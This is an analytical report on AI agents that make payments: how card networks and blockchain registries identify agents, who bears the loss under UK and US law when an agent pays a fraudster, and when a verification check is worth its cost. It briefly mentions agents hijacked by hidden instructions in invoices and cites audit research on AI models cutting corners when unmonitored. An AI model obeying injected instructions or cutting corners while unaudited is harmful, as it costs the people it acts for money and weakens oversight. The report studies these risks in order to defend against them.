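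Both pilots tested whether an institution could recognise an agent and confirm its permission, but neither required an agent to judge an unfamiliar counterparty. Hyundai Card's agent dealt with a single agent at the company's own bank, and Kinexys plans to try one-to-many dealings later. The invoices in the Visa pilot were already approved, so that pilot did not reproduce the decision in case B either. Daly concludes that agents are still far from choosing vendors, negotiating terms and completing transactions on their own.

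The pilots do address a problem for honest buyers. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a human visitor, looks suspicious to current fraud software but is routine for an agent. If a card company can recognise the agent, it should be able to approve more of these purchases without relaxing its other checks.

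### Public registries and fresh identities

Visa and Mastercard decide which agents enter their directories, but *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other without an existing relationship. Unlike the card schemes, it can help a buyer's agent look up a seller's agent as well as the reverse.

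Singh's (2026) guide for developers describes three registries in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*. One records who an agent is, another what its clients say about it, and the third whether independent validators have checked its work. To validate the work, other parties can repeat it and put up money that they stand to lose if they report falsely. Alternatively, a mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced the result, or secure hardware can confirm which program ran.

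These methods work best for tasks that a computer can repeat, such as a calculation. Most ordinary trade, such as a delivery of cardboard boxes, can't be rerun this way, so a buyer's agent would have to fall back on the reputation registry, which is the easiest part to manipulate.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the protocol spread rapidly before anyone had studied it empirically. C# Corner's *ERC 8004 Standard Explained*, a developers' guide, warns that one person can still create many identities and that false feedback is cheap on blockchains with low fees. Accepting feedback only from paying customers wouldn't help much for a service like the one in case A. At $0.007 a request, a seller could buy its own data a hundred times for 70 cents and get back everything except the fees.

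A seller with a bad score can also abandon it and come back under a new name. Suppose a seller can gain $500 by taking payments and not delivering, and building a new identity with an equally good score would cost $50. The seller would then make $450 by cheating, even if the registry's record of the old identity is accurate. The score deters only sellers who would lose more by starting again than they could gain by cheating.

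Buyers can respond by distrusting anyone new, which makes a fresh identity less valuable. But this also hurts honest newcomers, much as banks hurt small customers when they drop whole categories of business. A deposit that sellers forfeit for cheating targets cheats more precisely, if someone can reliably decide when cheating has occurred.

Another remedy is to tie the agent to something harder to replace, such as a registered company. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that an accredited issuer gives a company after comparing its details with official records. The foundation that runs the system has developed a digitally signed version, the vLEI, which lets a company prove its identity online and certify that a particular person holds a particular role. In principle, a company could certify its sales agent in the same way. The buyer's agent in case C could then confirm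 that the packaging company had authorised the agent it was negotiating with, a check that no institution now routinely makes.

Even so, a fraudster can register another company and obtain another identifier. But a company leaves more records than a wallet address does. The UK registry, for instance, lists a director's other companies, so an agent could notice that the director of a four-month-old supplier had already closed three similar firms. This check fails if the registry misidentifies the director or if the fraudster recruits someone else to take the post.

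Card networks have long faced the same problem with shops. When a bank cuts off a shop for fraud or other serious breaches, it can report the shop to a Mastercard database that other banks consult before taking on a new merchant. This makes it harder for the shop to return under a new name. But the database serves the banks, and a buyer's agent can't search it.

### Who can check whom?

The specifications largely confirm that institutions built these schemes to check the buyer's agent, and that the schemes do little to help the agent check the seller.

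| Scheme | Checks on the buyer's agent | Help in checking the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The shop verifies the agent, the user behind it and its permission | None described |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | The network registers the agent; the network and the shop verify its mandate | The user can list approved merchants |
| AP2 | The credential provider, shop and payment processor verify the mandates or the token | The shop signs its offer; the user can list approved merchants and payees |
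| x402 | The server or facilitator verifies the payment | None |
| ERC-8004 | The seller can look up the agent's record | The agent can look up the seller's record, if the seller has registered |

Visa's documents are the clearest example of checks on the agent. They set out three questions for the merchant to answer, all about the agent, and *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes validating the agent's signature as the merchant's primary task. The Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for the wider shopping process, does place some requirements on the seller. According to its *Payment Handler Guide* (2026), businesses that receive raw payment details typically have to accept security duties when they join. These duties help protect the buyer's card number but don't affect whether the goods will arrive.

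AP2 gives the buyer more protection than the other payment schemes do, because a signed offer stops the shop from later falsely claiming that it quoted a different price. But a copycat of a well-known shoe shop can sign offers too. AP2's merchant record contains only an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website, so it doesn't show who has vetted the business or how long it has traded.

A list of approved shops would help, but its value depends on who enforces it. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the purchase against the checkout mandate. This stops orders at honest shops that aren't on the list, but a dishonest shop can skip the check. The credential provider, which has no stake in the sale, separately enforces any list of payees in the payment mandate, so a principal who wants protection from dishonest shops should put the restriction there too. But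 a principal who wants the cheapest sneakers from any shop can't write such a list in advance, and agents are most useful for this kind of errand.

The same short record could cause trouble in case B because it has no field for a bank account. A payment to the supplier's new account might carry the same name and identifier as a payment to the old one. This may change, since Google designed the first version of AP2 around cards and planned to add bank transfers later.

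The imbalance is understandable, because shops already pass checks by the banks that process their card payments, while the agent is an unfamiliar visitor that might be a malicious bot. Fourez's 2025 account of the Mastercard scheme starts from retailers' worries about fraud and about whether the customer authorised the purchase. For card payments to established shops, the existing checks may well be enough. But the buyer's agent learns only that the shop can take cards, and with x402 there may be no bank on the seller's side.

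Letting a buyer's agent check a shop would need little new technology. AP2 already requires shops to sign their offers, so a shop's bank could issue a credential linking the signing key to the business it has vetted. The agent could then verify the shop much as the shop verifies the agent. But the bank would have to be willing to tell strangers something about its customer, which it currently has no duty to do.

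## Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong party?

When an agent pays a fraudster, the principal loses the money unless a rule shifts the loss to someone else. Several rules can, but most were written for payments made by people, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI agents.

### Why the principal answers for the agent

A contract binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, it can also bind a principal who withheld that authority but whose own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the agent had it. Suppose the owner in case C privately tells the agent to sign for six months at most, and the agent signs for twelve. If the owner had presented the agent to suppliers as its buyer, the packaging company could probably enforce the full £24,000.

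Strictly speaking, these rules cover only people and organisations. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the standard American definition of agency, which requires both principal and agent to consent, and software can't give legal consent. The law reaches much the same result by treating software as the principal's tool. Nearly every US state has adopted a statute under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has taken a similar position, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

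The agent can't be liable, because only a human or an organisation that can own property and appear in court can owe a debt. *How to Count AIs* proposes to change this with the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and defend lawsuits in its own name, so a cheated supplier could claim against it. The proposal assumes that AI systems will take more care if they lose resources they need for their goals when they cause harm. Even if that is right, an owner could put £500 into such a company and let it sign a £24,000 contract. The owners would remain responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so the law would probably also have to require minimum capital or insurance.

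### The changed bank details under UK rules

If the agent in case B pays the £900 and the new account is a fraudster's, the owner normally still owes the real supplier the full amount, because paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt. RUSI describes two routes to a refund, but an agent's payment might not qualify for either.

One route to a refund is to show that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must promptly refund one made without consent. Consent can be given in advance and cover a series of payments, so the bank would argue that the owner consented by setting the agent up to pay invoices and giving it the means to do so. The owner would reply that permission to pay a known supplier doesn't extend to an account number that a fraudster put in the invoice.

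The outcome probably depends on what the owner and the bank agreed beforehand, since the regulations let them choose the form consent takes. If the bank's terms count any instruction from the agent as consent, the bank has the stronger case. A signed mandate that allowed payments only to accounts already on file would help the owner. Under the regulations, a record that the agent used the right login doesn't necessarily prove consent, so the bank might not win on that alone.

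The other route covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most such losses to consumers, charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover). *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so the owner in case B would get back at least £800.

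But the rules define an APP scam as one in which the fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. The owner could point out that a company can only be deceived through whoever handles its payments. If a fraudster fools the bookkeeper, the company has a claim, and the agent is doing the bookkeeper's job. On the other hand, English criminal law once had a similar gap, because courts doubted that a machine could be deceived. Parliament closed it with the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements made to a system or device. RUSI finds that the refund rules don't specify how their definition applies to software.

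If the agent had asked the owner about the new account and the invoice had fooled the owner too, the payment would fit the APP definition much better. So asking a human can be worthwhile even if the human is no better at spotting the fraud, because it makes a refund more likely.

Who bears the loss also depends on whether the seller meant to deliver. If the packaging company in case C never intended to, a microenterprise that paid the first £2,000 by bank transfer could claim under the APP rules. The rules don't cover ordinary commercial disputes, such as when a company goes bust before filling an order it meant to deliver.

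### Transfers, cards and stablecoins in the US

Regulation E protects US consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who loses a bank card and reports the loss within two business days is usually liable for no more than $50 (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*). But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, even if that person ignored the customer's instructions. This exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

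If AI agents fall under this exception, a customer whose agent pays a fraudster may get nothing back. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues say in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that it is unresolved whether giving an agent account credentials counts as authorisation, and what follows if the agent breaks its instructions. A customer whose agent followed a fraudster's hidden instructions could argue that the fraudster initiated the transfer. Colliander reports that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an agent counts as an authorised intermediary.

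Banks have meanwhile set their own rules in their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as the customer's own. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes firmer wording from the agreement itself, which says an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". According to Colliander, customers are also liable when the agent exceeds its mandate, and they must withdraw its permission in time and keep proof that they did. Citi's new terms make customers bear the loss even if someone hacks their AI tool.

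The Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law allows, and US consumers can't sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. So the terms may shift less of the loss onto customers than they appear to, although they will probably discourage some customers from filing claims.

A US business in case B's position would be worse off, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Under state commercial law, the business generally bears the loss if its bank acted in good faith and followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure. An agent that logs in correctly would normally pass such a procedure.

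Card payments are safer for the buyer, because a cardholder can complain about the seller as well as the payment. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank reclaims the money through the card network from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the shop has vanished, its bank usually bears the loss. So if an agent buys shoes from a copycat site that sends nothing, the cardholder should get the money back. But if the agent orders the wrong size from an honest shop and the shop sends it, the usual grounds for a chargeback don't apply.

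Protection also varies by type of card, a point panellists discussed at a November banking conference (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). In the US, credit-card customers have a statutory right to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, while debit-card customers mostly have to rely on the card network's rules.

The stablecoin payment in case A has no comparable procedure. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E's protections don't extend to payments made directly in crypto. A consumer who buys stablecoins from a bank account may have protection for that transfer, but none when the agent spends the coins. Some issuers can freeze tokens, typically at the police's request, but a freeze doesn't refund the buyer. The loss on one $0.007 request hardly matters, but if a faulty agent makes 100,000 useless requests, the developer loses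 $700 and can claim only from the seller.

### What a party knew or should have asked

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and they treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. For example, an owner who strongly suspects that a supplier's laptops are stolen, and tells the agent not to look into it, is wilfully blind. Carelessness without any suspicion does not count as wilful blindness.

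Notice is easier to prove than actual knowledge because, under US commercial law, a person has notice of a fact if everything they know gives them reason to know it. English courts similarly ask whether the facts a party already had called for an explanation. Neither approach requires a buyer to investigate everyone, but a red flag (an observable sign that a deal may be fraudulent or unlawful) can create a duty to ask. New bank details on a familiar supplier's invoice are a well-known example.

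In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court decided that a bank has no general duty to question a payment its customer has clearly authorised. But if an agent gives the instruction and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe it is an attempt to defraud the customer, the bank must check with the customer before paying. The court had human agents in mind, such as dishonest company directors. A court could plausibly extend the duty to payments by a hijacked AI agent, since they may look just as suspicious to the bank even though the agent isn't dishonest.

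Notice also affects whether buyers can keep what they bought. Suppose an agent buys twenty laptops from a trader who paid a wholesaler for them with a bad cheque. In England and the US, a buyer who pays in good faith and without notice of the fraud can usually keep the laptops, as long as the wholesaler hasn't already cancelled its sale to the trader. A price far below market might count as notice. But if the trader stole the laptops, the wholesaler can generally recover them no matter how careful the buyer was.

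When software makes the purchase, it isn't obvious whose knowledge matters legally. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the program. That works for fixed rules, but no programmer writes a language model's individual decisions. A court might look instead at the principal's instructions or the agent's log. If the log records that a seller's address doesn't exist and the agent paid anyway, the principal will find it hard to claim not to have known.

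This gives principals a reason to want agents that investigate and record little. The notice rule reduces that incentive, because an obvious red flag counts against the principal even if the agent ignored it. But a principal with no reason for suspicion generally has no duty to look further, so a buyer whose agent never searched may be better placed than one whose agent found something and misjudged it.

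### Sanctions breaches without fault

Civil liability under US sanctions law is strict, so the Treasury doesn't have to prove that the payer knew or should have known that the payment breached sanctions. The UK has taken the same approach to civil penalties since June 2022, although a criminal conviction still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect. If a sanctioned person secretly owns the packaging company in case C, paying it is a breach even if no reasonable search would have revealed the owner.

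The payer's care affects the penalty for a sanctions breach. Under the US Treasury's enforcement guidelines, the base penalty for a $2,000 payment is $1,000 if the payer reported the breach and the case isn't egregious, and $10,000 if the payer didn't report it. In an egregious, unreported case, the base penalty is the legal maximum, which was $377,700 in 2025 under the main sanctions statute. Officials decide whether a case is egregious based partly on how reckless the payer was and how much it knew. They can also reduce the penalty if the payer had a sound compliance programme, or close the case with a warning letter. So a log showing a sensible search is useful to the principal even if the search missed the owner.

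### The cheapest preventer

People with insurance tend to take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. If banks refunded every agent's mistake in full, owners would have little reason to set payment limits or keep suppliers' phone numbers on file. Banks also have less reason to build better checks if they can pass every loss to their customers. The UK's APP rules are meant to limit both effects. The excess leaves the customer with a small part of the loss, and charging the receiving bank half the refund gives it a reason to look for mule accounts.

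The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Some US courts have reasoned this way about payments misdirected by false bank details. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), a buyer sent a fraudster $570,000 meant for trucks after hackers emailed false payment instructions. The court left the loss with the buyer, who had received conflicting instructions and could have phoned the seller to check. In a 2018 case about twenty Ford Explorers, a hacker had broken into the seller's email, and a federal appeals court told the lower court to determine how far each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

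In case B, a phone call to the supplier might take £5 of the owner's time, and the owner already has the right number. But the receiving bank can more easily notice that an account is three weeks old and sends all its money abroad, and the developer is better placed to make the agent resist hidden instructions. A £200,000 fix that prevented a thousand losses of £900 would save £900,000, but no single owner could make it or would find it worth paying for. Under Calabresi's principle, who should bear the loss therefore depends on which precaution failed, and finding that out could easily cost more than £900. This is a good reason for refund schemes to use simple rules, even if they sometimes charge the wrong party.

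### Principal, developer, bank or platform?

The case for leaving the loss with the principal is that the principal chose the agent, set its limits and gets the benefit of its work. The principal may also be the only one who knows when the agent's permission has ended. According to Colliander, a Wells Fargo spokesperson told *American Banker* that customers can withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

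Most principals can't inspect how an agent makes its decisions. Kolt argues that conventional monitoring may fail when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it acts at great speed and scale. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told an agent to stop but it carried on. That customer seems to have done all they could.

Developers can fix a weakness for all their users at once and spread the remaining losses among them through prices. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That argument is persuasive when the agent broke a clear spending limit, but less so when the principal set no limit. The developer also doesn't know the supplier and may not have chosen the tools the agent uses. The model and the agent may also come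 from different companies. If developers had to pay for every bad purchase, they would probably make their agents refuse unfamiliar sellers, including honest new ones.

Banks can see suspicious accounts that nobody else can, and they already refund many victims of fraud. Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might extend the approach used for authorised push payment (APP) fraud to agents by analogy, but warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It advises banks to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract. Banks may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer allowed.

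A bank that must pay for agents' mistakes can also refuse to deal with agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols for who is liable. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Banks may have other motives too, because US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

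A marketplace or search platform often decides which sellers the agent sees, and a marketplace can also withhold sellers' money or expel them. The platform may be able to prevent the loss at the lowest cost when several buyers have already complained about the same shop. Sharing scam warnings would help platforms act sooner, and the payments company Adyen urged Congress to make this easier for social platforms, payment companies and banks, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). But in case C the agent found the supplier itself, and in case A the only intermediary handled the payment and did not help choose the seller.

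At the same hearing, on 2 December, the financial technology company FIS argued that liability should follow the rules of whichever payment system the agent uses. This would be quick and predictable, but it would make protection depend on the payment method, which the agent may choose. An agent that saved 1% by paying in stablecoins might give up its principal's right to a chargeback without the principal noticing.

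For consumers and very small businesses, a better rule would have the bank refund the customer quickly, less a modest excess, whether the fraudster deceived the customer or the agent. The bank could then recover part of the cost from the receiving bank, or from the developer if the agent had broken a clear limit. Larger contracts are different, because a business about to commit £24,000 can ask for references or refuse to pay in advance. If it does neither and the supplier fails, there is little reason for anyone else to cover the loss.

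## When is one more check worth its cost?

The more of a loss the principal has to bear, the more a check that prevents it is worth. But checking also costs something when the counterparty is honest, because it takes time and sometimes turns a good deal away. Whether one more check is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the counterparty is bad
- L, the loss from dealing with a bad counterparty
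- G, the gain from dealing with an honest one
- s, the share of bad counterparties that the check catches
- f, the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest counterparties that the check wrongly flags
- c, the cost of running the check

Suppose the agent would go ahead without the check, and will refuse any counterparty the check flags. With probability p·s, the check saves the principal from losing L. With probability (1 − p)·f, it makes the agent turn down an honest deal worth G. It costs c every time. So the check is worth running when

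p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, use the formula for medical tests, where the patient may have a disease and treating the patient corresponds to refusing the party. They trace the formula to an 1884 paper by Charles Peirce on forecasting tornadoes.

A check is worth nothing if no result could change what the agent does. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) let seven language models test a partner's work before relying on it. In one set of scenarios, the models bought 108 tests they didn't need, 61 of which would have been useless even if free. A test can also be useful but cost more than it saves. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046.

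### The changed bank details in numbers

In case B, a £900 invoice arrives from a known supplier with new bank details. All the other numbers below are invented. Suppose 1% of such invoices are fraudulent, and paying an honest one on time saves the owner £100 in late fees and delivery delays. The agent has a check that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest invoices.

The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × £900 = £7.20. False alarms cost 0.99 × 0.02 × £100 = £1.98. The difference is £5.22, so the agent should run the check if it costs £1 and skip it if it costs £6.

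The answer depends heavily on p. If 5% of these invoices were fraudulent, the check would be worth £34.10. With these numbers, if no check is available, the agent should refuse to pay once p exceeds 10%. If it can run the check for £5, it should pay without checking when p is below about 1%, check when p is between 1% and 33%, and refuse without checking above that.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate usually rise together. When Srivastava and Paul set their fraud detectors to flag about 1% of honest traffic, the detectors caught 26% of attacks. At 20%, they caught 69%. Those detectors were built for much smaller payments, but if the check in case B had the same rates, the 1% setting would gain £1.35 per invoice and the 20% setting would lose £13.59.

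### When the bank has already checked

Now suppose the bank has already stopped 70% of the bad payees, without any false alarms. Of 10,000 invoices, 100 were bad, and 30 of those remain among the 9,930 that the bank let through, so the chance of fraud is about 0.30%. The agent's check prevents an expected loss of just under £2.18, and false alarms cost just over £1.99, so the check is worth only about £0.18. Stopping 70% of the frauds removes about 97% of the value of the agent's check, because there are just as many honest invoices to flag by mistake as before.

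The 70% is also invented, though it resembles a real figure. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. That figure covers payments the customer never authorised, whereas in case B the instruction comes from the customer's own agent, so the bank has less reason to suspect it. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from payments customers were tricked into making rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2%. So 70% is probably too high for case B.

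The £0.18 is also right only if the agent catches 80% of the frauds that the bank missed. That would be a coincidence, because the rate depends on how many of the same frauds both checks catch. Of every 100 bad payees, the bank stops 70 and the agent's check would catch 80. The agent would catch only 10 of the 30 that got through if its 80 included all of the bank's 70, but all 30 if its 80 included everything the bank missed.

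| Situation in case B | Most the agent's check is worth |
|---|---|
| No check by the bank | £5.22 |
| Bank stops 70%; agent catches 80% of the rest | £0.18 |
| Bank stops 70%; agent catches a third of the rest | −£1.09 |
| Bank stops 70%; agent catches all of the rest | £0.73 |

An agent that repeats the bank's comparison of names is close to the third row. The bank sees only the payment, so the agent would do better to look at other evidence, such as the email that carried the invoice, the original order, or the supplier's previous invoices. About 66% of authorised push payment fraud cases in the UK start online and 17% through telecoms, according to Scottish Legal News' *Fraud remains national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3bn*, so a buyer's agent may well have seen the advert or message that started the fraud.

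Some of the most useful information is in the agent's own records. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that buy financial data with a crypto wallet. When sellers asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 encounters. A bank can't easily tell that the second payment is a mistake, since the customer might want two copies. The agent could tell with almost no effort by checking its purchase history.

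The free check in the third row is worth −£1.09 because the agent refuses every flagged invoice, even though fewer than 5% of them are fraudulent. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives the standard result that free information can't hurt a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. An agent that understood how few flagged invoices were fraudulent would pay them anyway, and the check would be worth zero.

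The same paper points out that the standard result can fail when several parties interact. The legal rules on notice are an example, because a red flag in the agent's log can count against the principal.

### What counts as the loss

L should be the loss that remains after any refund. If the owner in case B were certain to get £800 back, L would be £100, and the check would prevent an expected loss of only 80p, even if the bank ran no check of its own. That is less than the £1.98 cost of false alarms, so the owner would have no financial reason to run the check even if it were free. The banks would still lose £800 on each fraud, which is the moral hazard problem again. If the agent pays in stablecoins, there is usually no refund, and L is the full £900.

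False alarms also vary in how easily they can be reversed. Holding a legitimate invoice for an hour may cost nothing, whereas cancelling the order could cost the whole £100. An agent that can pause a payment can therefore reasonably use a more sensitive check than one that can only pay or refuse.

When the potential loss is very large, checking may not be enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on stored information, such as a customer's address from sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably use the address unchecked to send routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. The paper shows that as the potential loss grows, the best choice can move from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check.

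In Case B, suppose the check costs £5, the bank has checked nothing, and the gain from an honest payment is still £100. The agent should pay without checking if the possible loss is below about £870, check if it is between £870 and about £46,000, and refuse to pay if it is higher. The check misses a fifth of frauds, so a clean result still leaves about a 0.2% chance of fraud, and above £46,000 that is too much risk to take for £100. A more reliable check would raise the upper limit.

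The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing £100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of £1,000. That is reasonable for a large company but not for one that the loss would bankrupt. If losing £24,000 would close a business worth £150,000 to its owner, L is closer to £150,000. In such cases, reducing the possible loss is often cheaper than investigating further. The business in case C could ask to pay each month on delivery, and would then need to know much less about the packaging company.

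Fraud also harms people other than the buyer. If each successful fraud in case B did £500 of harm to others, for instance by funding another fraud, counting that harm would add £4.00 to the value of the check. But false alarms harm others too. If each one cost an honest supplier £200, counting that would subtract £3.96. So an agent's concern for third parties doesn't clearly justify more checking. Sanctions are different, because the law forbids the payment however much the principal would gain from it.

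### Dealing with the same party again

In case A, a $0.007 payment can justify almost no checking. Even if 10% of data services were bad and a check caught 80% of them, the check would prevent an expected loss of about a twentieth of a cent. But if the agent planned 100,000 requests to the same service, the possible loss would be $700, and the same check would be worth up to $56, less the cost of false alarms. The agent should therefore decide about the seller once rather than at each payment.

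The agent can also test a seller with a small purchase. One request costs $0.007, less than most research, and shows whether the service returns plausible data. In case C, ordering for a single month would show whether the company can deliver boxes.

Chu and Huang give an example in which this kind of learning is worth a slightly higher immediate cost. A planner could reserve routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one showed whether that adviser was any good, and lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

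Repeat business also gives sellers a reason to behave. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models AI agents that buy answers from language models and resell them. Verifying the answers is costly, and customers can't see whether the resellers do it. The resellers verify nothing in one-off sales, but they do verify when customers would leave for good after a wrong answer and the resellers care enough about future income. A buyer who expects to come back can therefore assume a somewhat lower p, as long as the seller expects it too.

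Trial purchases can mislead an agent because a fraudster can deliver several small orders honestly and then cheat on a large one. The agent should treat a good record on £50 orders as weak evidence about a £5,000 order.

### Several checks in a row

An agent usually has more than one check available. In case B, the owner can phone the supplier on a known number, which takes about £5 worth of the owner's time. Suppose the call catches 95% of frauds with no false alarms, and the agent's own check costs 1p. The agent could then use its own check to decide which invoices the owner should call about.

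| Policy in case B | Net value per invoice, no check by the bank | Net value after the bank stops 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's check; refuse if flagged | £5.21 | £0.17 |
| Phone call about every invoice | £3.55 | −£2.42 |
| Agent's check; phone call if flagged | £6.69 | £1.94 |

The combination does best in both columns, mainly because a false alarm now costs a £5 call instead of a £100 deal. Without the bank's check, the owner has to make a call for fewer than 3% of invoices. After the bank's check, the agent's own check is well worth running if a flag leads to a phone call, but hardly so if it leads to refusal.

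The agent should stop checking when, given what it has already found, no remaining check is worth its cost. If the agent's check comes back clean, the chance of fraud drops from 1% to about 0.2%. A phone call would then prevent an expected loss of about £1.76, so the agent should pay without calling. If the check raises a flag, the chance of fraud is about 29%, and the agent would refuse the deal without a call. A call is then worth about £58 because it would let the agent go ahead with most of the honest deals.

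Wang and colleagues built a system that recalculates in this way after each result. In a simulated environment, it spent 34% less on verification than a fixed policy with the same information, and both scored zero on the test's measure of harmful approvals. They also found that looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon, because two checks may be useful only together. For example, a matching account name and a confirming email might justify a large payment together, but not separately. Their system therefore looks two steps ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

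The order of the checks also matters. Böttcher and Felder show that when treatment requires two positive tests, the order changes the cost but not the combined result. The first test should be cheap and seldom trigger the second.

Refusing whenever any check raises a flag works much worse when there are many checks. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of traffic, together sent 47% of it for review.

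These calculations all assume that the checks' errors are independent, but Böttcher and Felder warn that test results may be correlated in practice. For example, if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's email account, an agent that reads the invoice and then emails the supplier to confirm it is relying on the fraudster for both checks.

### Spot checks and sellers who adapt

If the chance of fraud is fixed, the agent has no reason to check payments at random. It should check every similar payment if the check is worth its cost, and none if it isn't. Spot checks are useful when the same party has many opportunities to cheat, or when the risk of being caught might deter it.

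*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the first situation. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and notices 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. By the same arithmetic, if the business in case C counted the boxes in a random 40% of its monthly deliveries and noticed 80% of shortfalls, it would have a 99% chance of catching a supplier that shorted every delivery for a year.

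Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) describe a loan applicant who can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Any chance above 20% is enough to deter faking. Because audits also produce false accusations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters cheating.

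An agent acting for a single buyer can seldom impose a large penalty. If a fraudster stands to gain £900 and loses only £100 when caught, deterrence requires a 90% chance of detection, which spot checks are unlikely to provide. If a marketplace holds a £2,700 deposit that the fraudster would forfeit, a 25% chance is enough.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, simulated a trader that had to justify its proposals to a risk manager, with language models playing both roles. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals. Checking one randomly chosen claim in each audit worked about as well as checking all four, with bad approvals at around 1% or below in both cases. But in the main experiment bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits, so the result is weak evidence that the spot checks deterred anything. The simulation also assumed that audits never make mistakes.

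Successful deterrence also makes checking look like a waste of money. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game between an AI model that may cut corners and an auditor that pays for each inspection. If the auditor always inspects, the model behaves and the auditor would rather stop, but if the auditor never inspects, the model cheats. The game settles between these extremes, where heavier penalties lead to fewer audits and no more honesty, while cheaper audits do produce more honesty. A principal can avoid some of this by committing in advance to a fixed rate of random inspections.

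Cheats can evade a fixed threshold by staying just below it. *TessPay* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, uses lighter checks for payments under $10 and escrow for payments from $10 to $1,000. A seller who knew this could try to avoid escrow by taking about $900 in 91 payments of $9.90. One of Srivastava and Paul's price checks ended up allowing bills of up to 1.45 times the quote, so a seller could charge 1.4 times the quote and still pass.

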